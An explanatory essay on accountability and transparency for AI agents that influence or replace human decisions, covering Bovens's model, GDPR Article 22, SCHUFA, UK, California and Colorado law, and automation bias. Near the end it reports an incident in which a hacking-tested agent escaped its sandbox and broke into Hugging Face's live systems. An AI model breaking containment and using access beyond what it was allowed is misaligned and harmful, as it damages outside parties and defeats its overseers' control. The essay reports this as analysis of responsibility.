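# Transparency and accountability requirements for AI agents that influence or replace human decisions

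## Agents, decisions and what it means to be accountable

Transparency and accountability requirements for AI agents are the laws, standards and working practices that require someone to disclose what an agent does, explain the decisions it influences or makes, and answer for the results. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions with limited human direction. Lenders, employers, hospitals and public offices use agents to recommend, prepare or make decisions about people. Most of the ideas for governing agents predate the software and come from the study of government, where scholars have long asked how to make officials with power over others explain themselves.

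The word "agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasises work done for the customer. Anthropic describes them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool ...", which emphasises the software's control over its own steps (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots). Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree, along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time.

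*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) probably gives the most useful description of an agent for questions of accountability. An agent receives a task in ordinary language, and a language model decides during the work which actions to take, how many, and in what order. The agent acts through tools such as database queries, web requests and email, and its work forms a path of discrete steps, each with an input and an output. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, contrast such agents with older AI systems, which work as passive tools on strictly defined tasks. A bank that buys a scoring formula knows beforehand what operation the formula will perform on every application. If the bank uses an agent instead, it knows what the software can do but has to look at the path afterwards to find out what the agent did.

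### A refused loan

In an invented example, a woman who earns £2,100 a month applies online for £8,000 to replace her van. The lender uses an agent to handle applications of this size. The agent asks her for three months of payslips, but one is a blurred photograph that it can't read, so it enters zero for that month and calculates her average income as £1,400. It sends that figure and her identity details to a scoring company, which returns a score of 561. The lender's cut-off is 580, so the agent emails her a refusal and closes the file. No employee reads any of it.

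The developer of this agent is the software company that built it, using another company's language model. The deployer is the lender, which put it into use. The user is whoever gives the agent its instructions, here an employee in the lender's credit team. The affected person is the applicant, whose interests are at stake whether or not she uses the agent herself. A regulator, in this case a financial supervisor, oversees the lender.

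*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the arrangement as a variation on ordinary agency, in which one person acts for another. The user delegates authority to the agent, and the developer is an extra party who sets limits on what the agent can do. This description suits someone who asks an assistant to book a holiday, but it fits the loan badly because the person with the most to lose delegated nothing and the agent was not acting for her.

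### Answering to someone

Most of this literature borrows its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration who wanted to establish whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anybody. The word had become, in his phrase, "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he wanted a definition narrow enough to test. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, or account-giver, and a forum, or account-taker. The actor must explain and justify to the forum what it did. The forum has the right to question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences.

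Each part of the definition rules something out. A lender that explains its refusals only when it chooses to is under no obligation to explain them. A page on its website about "responsible AI" addresses the general public rather than a particular party who can question the lender. An apology that reports what happened without defending or conceding anything doesn't justify the conduct. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, also lists the standards for judging the conduct, which Bovens left implicit. The agent applied the lender's cut-off correctly, but whether it did its job depends on whether the standard is the lender's credit policy or some duty to check an applicant's documents with care.

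The part about consequences has been the most contested. Some scholars held that reporting, justifying and debating were enough. Bovens disagreed, arguing that the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. He wrote "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but still gets people redress, and because the people judging an account sometimes approve of what they find. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the same idea to AI and argues more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction, since nothing else compels a powerful party to turn up, accept the verdict and change its behaviour.

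The political scientist Staffan Lindberg takes a narrower view. As Kun reports, he counts only the penalty for failing to give a proper account as part of accountability. By his definition, a lender that fully explained its mistake would have been accountable even if the applicant still had no van, and any fine for the mistake itself would not count as accountability. Bovens's version covers penalties for both silence and bad conduct, so it better fits decisions that harm people.

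How far scholars agree on what accountability means depends on how one counts their definitions. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review by Marcel Kaba of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptions of the word. Schillemans (2013), in *The Public Accountability Review*, found more agreement in 210 papers from 40 journals in six disciplines. Only about half of the papers defined accountability formally, but roughly three quarters of those that did stayed within what he calls a minimal consensus. In that consensus, accountability means owing answers to someone with a legitimate claim, is a relation between parties, and concerns past conduct. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kaba counted variants while Schillemans looked for a shared core. Schillemans also noticed that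 some authors started from that core and then diverged.

### Information, debate, judgment

Schillemans also divides the accountability process into three phases, building on Bovens and the political scientist Richard Mulgan. In the information phase, the account-giver reports on its conduct. In the debating phase, the account-taker assesses the report, asks for more information and raises objections, while the account-giver responds and defends itself. In the judgment phase, the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides whether to impose any sanctions available to it.

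The agent's task ends when it emails the refusal to the applicant, and the accountability process starts when she asks why. In the information phase, the lender has to tell her which documents the agent used, what income it calculated, what score she received and what the cut-off was. In the debating phase, she replies that she was paid in all three months and asks why the agent entered a zero when it could have asked for a better photograph. A credit officer now has to open the file. He may say that the cut-off is sound and the photograph was unusable, and she may reply that neither point explains the zero. In the judgment phase, someone decides whether the refusal stands, perhaps the lender's complaints team, an ombudsman or a court.

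Kun observes that work on accountable AI concentrates on the request for information and the response, and often does not mention debate, the middle stage. In the loan case, that omission would be serious. "Monthly income: £1,400" truthfully reports the figure the agent used, but only the applicant knows the figure is wrong, and she needs a chance to tell someone who will check.

The applicant can ask questions, but she can impose few consequences beyond taking her business elsewhere. In Bovens's account, the consequences can come from someone other than the questioner. An auditor, for example, may expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister. The consequences can also include more than punishment. Cranefield and Oren adopt four remedies from Elizabeth Gibbons's work on social accountability, and all four apply here. Redress would be a fresh assessment with the right income. Compensation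 would cover the weeks she could not work. A sanction might be a fine on the lender, and a guarantee of non-repetition would be a change to the agent so that it asks again whenever it cannot read a page.

Real cases have more than one account-taker and more than one possible account-giver. Bovens calls these the problems of many eyes and many hands. The applicant cares about one payslip, while the regulator may want to know how many other refusals rest on an unreadable page, and a court will ask what the law required. Among the possible account-givers, the developer built the document reader, the credit team set the cut-off and the scoring company worked from a number it had no reason to doubt. An account-taker can hold individuals responsible in proportion to what each contributed, which is the fairest approach but also the slowest. Or it can treat the organisation as a single actor, as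 courts and administrative bodies often do, and leave the organisation to work out who was responsible. The applicant would surely prefer this second approach, in which the lender answers to her and then, as an account-taker itself, demands an account from the developer.

### Responsibility, liability, transparency and control

"Responsibility" has two common meanings, and arguments about AI slide between them. It can mean a duty to see to a task, which looks forward: the credit team is responsible for checking that the agent reads documents properly. It can also look back, to credit or blame for an outcome. Even in the backward-looking sense, Cranefield and Oren note, having caused a failure does not make a party blameworthy, since ability, knowledge and intention come into it too. (Whether any human deserves blame for a step that no human foresaw is the dispute over the "responsibility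 gap".)

A person can be responsible for something without being accountable for it, whether "responsible" means having caused it or having been assigned to work on it. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example of the first kind from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which someone who leaves a seat empty on a bus may be responsible for the marriage of the two strangers who end up side by side, but nobody will call that person to account for it. Business managers make the second distinction in charts that assign the work on a project. Several people may be responsible for an activity, meaning that they work on it, while exactly one is accountable and gives the final yes or no.

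Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. It is one of the consequences an account-giver may face, but it can exist with very little accounting, as when a company pays a settlement and explains nothing. Someone can also give an account without being liable. Cranefield and Oren describe a contractor who followed every safety regulation and so has no case to answer after an accident, though a tribunal may still hear the contractor's account and recommend new precautions.

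Transparency means making information about an agent or its decisions available to someone who can use it. People often equate it with accountability. Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, questioned another common assumption, that transparency produces accountability. He argued that publicity works through shame, so the shameless may have nothing to fear from exposure. According to Cranefield and Oren's summary, Fox separates three capacities that an institution may or may not have: to give access to information, to demand explanations, and to sanction or compensate.

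Suppose the lender publishes a description of its agent, with refusal rates. Fox calls this kind of access to existing information opaque transparency, and the applicant could read every word without learning anything about her payslip. If she has the power to demand an answer, somebody must produce new information, namely an explanation of the zero. Fox counts this as clear transparency and also as a soft form of accountability. The hard form needs the power to sanction or compensate. Bovens has a stricter definition of accountability, which excludes answers without any possible consequence. Both agree that openness gives an account-taker information to work with, but that somebody must still hold that role and have the means to act.

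In current policy on agents, control is the related concept most easily mistaken for accountability. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, states that "humans must remain accountable" but acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes making humans "meaningfully accountable" by defining checkpoints that require human approval. In Bovens's terms, a checkpoint is first of all a form of control, a power to direct conduct beforehand. An employee at a checkpoint could have stopped the refusal, but requiring approval does not settle whether that employee, or the lender, must afterwards justify letting it through. According to the law firm CMS, in *Singapore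 Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the framework goes beyond checkpoints by also telling organisations to give users enough information to hold them accountable, and to clarify how obligations divide between them and outside parties such as model developers.

### Answering for an agent, and agents that answer

Cranefield and Oren think computer scientists have focused too much on software as an object whose behaviour humans track, justify or constrain. They ask what an agent would need to participate in accountability itself, by keeping the records it may need, giving an account when another party asks, demanding accounts from others and improving how it works as a result. In their example, a delivery robot in an earthquake-relief operation arrives hours late. The human operator questions it and learns that it had gone round a rescue robot and met an obstacle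 missing from its map. It had not requested a new map because its rules allowed that only when the old one was at least a day out of date. The operator cuts the limit to an hour. Earlier work, such as the formal model of Matteo Baldoni and colleagues, deals mainly with the information phase of accountability, and Cranefield and Oren want agents that can also take part in open-ended debate.

They expect sanctions to work on such agents too, because a rational agent will put more effort into goals it may have to answer for. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that an AI system can be an account-giver at all, since nobody can sue or imprison it and it cannot feel remorse. *Follow the Norm* (2026) adds the practical worry that human-like systems encourage users to treat them as accountable persons, which they are not.

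The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the two papers describe different purposes for a consequence. A penalty in an agent's objectives, or a new rule about old maps, may well improve what the agent does next, but it doesn't compensate anyone for a lost month's work. The lender's agent could reasonably handle the information phase, and much of the debate, by telling the applicant at midnight which payslip it failed to read and asking her for another copy. If what it tells her is false, the lender has to answer for that as well.

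## When a recommendation counts as a decision

In the loan example, the lender's agent refused the applicant by itself. It compared her score of 561 with the cut-off of 580, sent an email and closed the file. This is substitution, meaning that an agent's output takes effect without a human judgment that could have changed it. Suppose the agent had instead sent the file to a credit officer with the note "decline, score below cut-off", and the officer had weighed the note and refused her. The agent would then have had influence, meaning that its output shaped a decision a human still made. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a human could have changed the outcome. An officer can't change it if the screen offers only a "confirm" button, or if the file arrives an hour after the applicant receives the email.

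Whether software recommends or decides matters because many legal rights apply only when it decides. In the EU, when software alone refuses a loan, the applicant can generally ask for a person to intervene, give her view and contest the result. If a loan officer refuses her after considering the software's advice, she keeps her ordinary data rights, such as access to her file, but may lose these additional rights. A lender therefore has a reason to add a person to the process, even one who contributes nothing, because doing so can reduce its obligations. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, distinguishes two legal roles for human review, which helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated" and is also a compliance task in its own right.

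### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a decision covered by this right, so an EU lender running the agent from the loan example would clearly need one of the exceptions.

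The legal position of the company that supplied the score was less clear until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on it in December 2023. The dispute in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. When the data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to intervene, OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

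The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. They found the second condition met because SCHUFA produced the score by automated means, which nobody disputed. For the third, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They concluded that a score that plays such a "determining role" is itself a decision under Article 22.

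The CJEU also wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then demand the logic behind the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing, or get it from the lender, which generally does not have it. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception covers it. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's statute on scoring could serve as an exception, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production.

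The ruling matters for AI agents because the judges looked for automation in how SCHUFA made the score. For that purpose, it did not matter whether a bank employee signed the refusal. Article 22 still covers the score when an employee nearly always follows it.

Commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies a weakness in the CJEU's reasoning. It was less clear that a score is a decision, and the CJEU settled the matter by relying on the referring court's account of how lenders behave. As a result, if one bank treats a score as conclusive and another treats it as background, the agency may have made a decision in the first case but not the second, even though it ran the same calculation.

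It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. When a lender's own agent advises the lender's own officer, the lender has the reasoning and makes the decision, so the gap that worried the judges does not arise. The broad reading of "decision" could still apply, and would probably cover an officer who follows the agent almost every time, but the CJEU wrote its ruling for a case with three separate parties.

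The European Commission has since proposed loosening Article 22 through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) also objects to moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member governments have been less keen on the change. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February, and in March EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's draft appeared to drop the amendment to Article 22's structure. The package's AI provisions then moved ahead separately and reached provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*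 (2026). The Article 22 amendment was not among those provisions, and the existing wording applies until Parliament and the Council agree to change it.

### Newer tests in the UK, California and Colorado

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. California's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the parts about automated decisions.

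Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) dates its repeal to 14 May 2026. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

| Law | Which outputs it covers | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
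| EU: Article 22, as the CJEU reads it | Those that software alone produces and that play a determining role in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The article contains no definition of human involvement |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement" | The Act leaves "meaningful" open, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts |
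| California: section 7001(e) | Those a business uses to make a significant decision without human involvement | The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | Those that are more than a minor factor in a consequential decision and affect its outcome, for example by ranking or scoring | A human's involvement does not lift the duties, and a consumer can ask for human review after an adverse outcome |

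These laws differ on cases where an officer reads the agent's advice, thinks about it and usually follows it. In California and the UK, the officer's involvement takes the decision outside the special rules. Colorado's rules still apply, because they cover recommendations that affect the outcome.

The California Privacy Protection Agency nearly adopted a rule like Colorado's. Its first draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as "a primary factor" (quoted in *What Is ADMT*, a guide from the human resources association SHRM). The final rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* sets out the rules' three requirements for human involvement. The agency's *Final Statement of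 Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) attributes the narrower scope to a decision to focus, "at this time", on the riskier uses and to simplify compliance. The agency also removed insurance and criminal justice from its list of significant decisions, and left open the option of widening the definition later.

If an officer had properly reviewed the van buyer's file before refusing her, Colorado's broader test would give her more rights than California's. Within 30 days of the refusal, a lender in Colorado would have to describe the decision and the agent's part in it in plain language. She could have the false income figure corrected, but not the score itself, because the duty to correct excludes opinions, predictions and scores. She could also ask for a human to reconsider the refusal, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a lender with thousands of small loans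 would surely try to rely on that limit.

The UK has also changed the rules for decisions that count as automated. The old article prohibited significant decisions that were solely automated unless an exception applied. The new articles allow most of them, provided that the organisation tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The main remaining prohibition covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, and it also has exceptions.

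The Act does not say what makes involvement meaningful, so much depends on the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Under its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), the human should assess the case while the outcome can still change, have the authority and discretion to change it, understand the system's limits, and take account of the data behind the recommendation. This must happen for every decision, because spot checks leave some people with no human involvement. The engineers who designed the system don't count as human involvement, because their work ended before anyone applied. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*, 2026).

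### Hard cases

A reviewer who approves 99.9 per cent of an agent's recommendations changes ten out of every 10,000. If the agent made ten mistakes in those 10,000, she may have caught them all. If it made 200, she missed at least 190. Nobody can judge her reviewing from the approval rate without also knowing the agent's error rate, and an organisation that relied on her to find the errors will usually not know it.

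None of the three newer laws uses the rate as its test. Colorado requires that a reviewer "does not default to the system output", and California requires her to analyse the output along with other relevant information. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) reports the ICO's warning that decisions may be solely automated in law if reviewers routinely agree with the outputs and cannot show that they genuinely assessed them. So the organisation needs evidence of what the reviewer did, such as which documents she opened and how long she spent. A better check would be to insert known errors into her queue and count how many she catches, as airports do with images of fake weapons in the X-ray feed.

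The 2025 Act sets a much easier standard for British intelligence services, treating a decision as automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under this definition, decisions would not count as automated even if a reviewer approved all 10,000 recommendations unread, because the reviewer had the opportunity to reject each one.

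An agent that never issues a refusal can still replace the human decision-maker by choosing which files the human sees. The ICO found this happening in recruitment when it spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Most of the employers regarded their software as decision support because a manager picked the candidates to go forward from a dashboard of scores. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its illustrative case, the software marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all of them, but he reads the greens, looks at some ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the reds as solely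 automated decisions and the decisions on the greens as human ones, although both occur in the same recruitment round.

Whether a recommendation counts as a decision seems to depend on the applicant, so lawyers have to apply the test to each applicant rather than to the system. The applicant who most needs a human reader is the one whose file the software ranked at the bottom. The problem may be common. In a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, cited by the ICO, 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

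Colorado's statute handles part of this well, since its definition of influence expressly includes "constraining" and "ranking". But it exempts a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, route or present information for human review of administrative processing. Routing can keep a file from being read, and summarising can be just as decisive. If the credit officer in the loan example sees "average monthly income £1,400", she can review that summary conscientiously and still refuse the loan, because the unreadable payslip is not on her screen. Colorado's definition of meaningful review would help here, since it requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence. However, it applies only once a consumer has asked for review, and the exemption may mean that the consumer never learns they could ask.

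The tests work worst on an assistant that persuades its own user. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to accept a settlement from his insurer, and it talks him into accepting. He made the decision, so in ordinary terms the chatbot only influenced it. No organisation reviewed his case or refused him anything. Colorado's law excludes conversational tools that are neither marketed nor intended for consequential decisions and whose terms of use prohibit such use. The exclusion makes sense for a company selling a general assistant, but it does little for someone who ignored the terms or never read them.

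The ICO's draft comes closer to covering persuasion. It treats a video service's choice of what to recommend as a solely automated decision, whose effect is normally insignificant but can become significant when the system exploits a weakness. Its examples are recommendations that nudge susceptible teenagers towards unhealthy eating, and a children's game that profiles players to keep them playing. The user's own choice doesn't count as human involvement in either example. That reasoning doesn't extend easily to the insurance settlement, because advice that a person sought and could have rejected isn't obviously manipulation. Consumer law and the rules on professional advice probably fit that case better than a test designed for credit scores.

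### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

All these tests assume that a person with authority, training and information will notice when the software is wrong. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared 41 policies that prescribed human oversight with the research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He also argued that the policies lent legitimacy to faulty tools, because officials could point to the human in charge, and shifted blame from the agencies that bought the tools to the employees who operated them.

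Green was writing before most offices had language models, but newer experiments have produced similar results. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and signalled race through names and membership of affinity groups. Participants who had no AI advice, or advice that favoured no group, chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them. The participants were online and had no job to fill. A manager who must work with the new recruit might take more care, although the ICO's evidence from real employers is not encouraging.

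Doctors also followed bad advice, despite their expertise and professional duty. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, and each diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT available. One group received only sound suggestions, while the other received suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered accuracy on those cases by about 23 percentage points.

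The trial was small, and it used written cases, which leave out the patient, who might have said something that revealed the error. It matters for the law because the doctors had 20 hours of training. California requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, and Colorado requires one with training in review. These doctors could fairly have claimed to meet both requirements.

Defenders of human review reply that most of these set-ups are poor because the reviewer sees the machine's answer first, has little time, and gains nothing by disagreeing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces that make people stop and think, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. In an experiment with 199 participants, these interfaces reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. But participants rated the designs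 that helped most the worst, which may be why few companies sell them.

A further condition is what the reviewer can add to the agent's assessment. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to gain when the people alone outperformed the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. A credit officer who sees only the same score and summary as the agent is unlikely to improve on its recommendation, whereas one who can phone the applicant and ask about March's payslip has access to information the agent lacked.

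Reviewers also need real authority. In its 2019 advice, the ICO wanted them to be confident that they would not be penalised for overriding the system. A productivity target can undermine that confidence even if nobody threatens them. LOTI adds that review should be timely and competent. Employers buy screening software to save labour, as the ICO acknowledges, and the cost of review that meets these conditions for every applicant may use up much of the saving. The ICO accepts that an employer may prefer to automate openly and provide the safeguards, which is probably more honest for some high-volume decisions. Its draft impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

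Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case and reject it. The experiments since 2022 make that demand look more reasonable, because a reviewer who seems competent on paper can perform poorly in practice, and only a trial will show whether this happens.

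### Decisions reserved for people

Another response is to reserve some decisions for people, however well software performs. Article 22 of the GDPR does this weakly, since a contract or consent can lift the prohibition. The regulation's preamble adds that solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child. The better argument for reserving decisions is that a person facing prison or the loss of a child has a claim to be heard by somebody who can be moved by what she says and make an exception. Bovens's account of accountability also offers some support, since it requires someone who can explain the decision and face consequences for it. But an organisation can do both for software it deploys, so this argument supports a duty on the organisation more than a ban.

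Reserving decisions for humans can also harm people, because human judges and officials are often inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced, and the rule may keep a worse decision-maker in place. It may also fail in practice. If reviewers follow advice as readily as Wilson and Qazi found, an agent that writes a judge's briefing may in effect make the decision reserved for the judge. An effective rule would have to limit the agent's influence as well as forbid it from replacing the judge, perhaps by withholding its recommendation until she has recorded her own view.

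Leaders of AI companies have argued over whether humans should hand decisions to AI. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued publicly for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. All three companies compete to sell AI systems to the same customers, so their statements are weak evidence of what any of them would do.

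Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. This distinction is useful at the extremes. A self-driving car makes life-critical choices, but its passenger chose the destination and a legislature wrote the traffic laws.

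A lending agent may apply a human's decision or make its own, depending on how much discretion the lender gives it. The ICO makes a comparable distinction between software that only rejects a type of payment card, which applies a human's decision, and software that evaluates a tenant's history, which makes its own. If a credit committee sets the cut-off score at 580 and the agent applies it, the agent is carrying out the committee's decision, though the score already reflects somebody's judgment about who repays. If the lender tells the agent to keep defaults below 3 per cent and lets it move the cut-off, the agent is setting credit policy for every applicant. An officer who reviews refusals one at a time may never notice that the policy has changed.

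## Whether anyone can be responsible for what an agent does

Suppose the lender in the loan example lets its agent move the cut-off score to keep defaults below 3 per cent. After a few months, the agent finds that people who photograph their payslips default slightly more often than people who upload files, and it starts requiring a higher score from them. Nobody at the lender asked for this rule or knew about it. The developer could not have predicted it, because the agent learned it from the lender's own loans. An applicant who loses a loan because of the rule can demand an explanation and perhaps compensation from the lender. It is harder to say whether any person deserves blame. Philosophers have disagreed about such cases since Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is to blame.

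### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from the widely accepted view that a person is responsible for what she does only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, which lets her control it, and she accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. If the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

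The next premise is that learning machines remove both foresight and control, because they change their own rules while they work. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise overall waiting times, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. The wait is also not a defect in the usual sense, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Human supervision often can't help, because the machine either has information the supervisor lacks or works too fast.

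Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer or the operator for such behaviour. He thinks society will not give up these machines, so it must find a way to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible. But he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his conclusion broader than his premises support. It may be unfair to blame a manufacturer for behaviour it could not foresee but still reasonable to make it pay for the consequences.

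Matthias's lift kept learning while in use, whereas most current agents run on a language model whose training has already ended. DeBardeleben (2026) writes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that any continuity between tasks usually comes from the surrounding software. A developer can therefore test the same model that the lender will use, but this doesn't make the agent predictable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which applies Matthias's argument to agents, lists several ways an agent can depart from its user's instructions, including errors, invented information and commands planted by outsiders. The premise about foresight still holds in a weaker form, because nobody can predict each step, although a developer can estimate how often steps go wrong.

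### Choosing to deploy

The simplest objection to Matthias's claim about control is that nobody forced the lender to use an agent. His own account of ordinary machines supports this objection, since he holds that an operator accepts responsibility by switching the machine on. He thinks this stops being true once she can't predict what the machine will do. But an operator who knows she can't predict it, and still lets it decide about other people, controls whether those people face the risk at all. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warning of their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is surely the main one for the person stuck on the 34th floor.

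In another footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might know that 97 per cent of its lifts perform almost perfectly, but he says that a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. Yet people are often responsible for harms even when they could foresee only how often they would happen. A restaurant that leaves chicken out of the fridge overnight is responsible if a customer falls ill, even though it couldn't have known which one would. Likewise, if the lender knows that one in fifty of its agent's refusals rests on a misread document, it has foreseen the van buyer's refusal well enough to be responsible for it.

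An incident in July 2026 shows how far human choices can shape what an agent does unsupervised. As DeBardeleben describes it, OpenAI was testing an agent's hacking ability when the agent escaped the test environment through an unknown software flaw. It then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for solutions to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No one foresaw and directed each of them, but OpenAI set up the conditions for them all by telling the agent to pursue advanced hacking, weakening its tendency to refuse such work, and relying on containment that failed. How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on the ordinary question of whether it took enough care, given how safe the containment looked beforehand.

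A company can also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Kiener (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems do create responsibility gaps, and asks whether people could close them at will by taking responsibility. The answer depends largely on what they take responsibility for. The lender can promise to explain every refusal and to compensate anyone its agent treats wrongly, and the promise binds it even if it couldn't have foreseen the error. But a promise can't make the lender blameworthy, because blame depends on what it did. Most applicants would probably prefer the promise to being able to blame the lender. The promise is worth little, though, if the lender has a junior credit officer sign it, since he has neither the money to compensate anyone nor the authority to change the agent.

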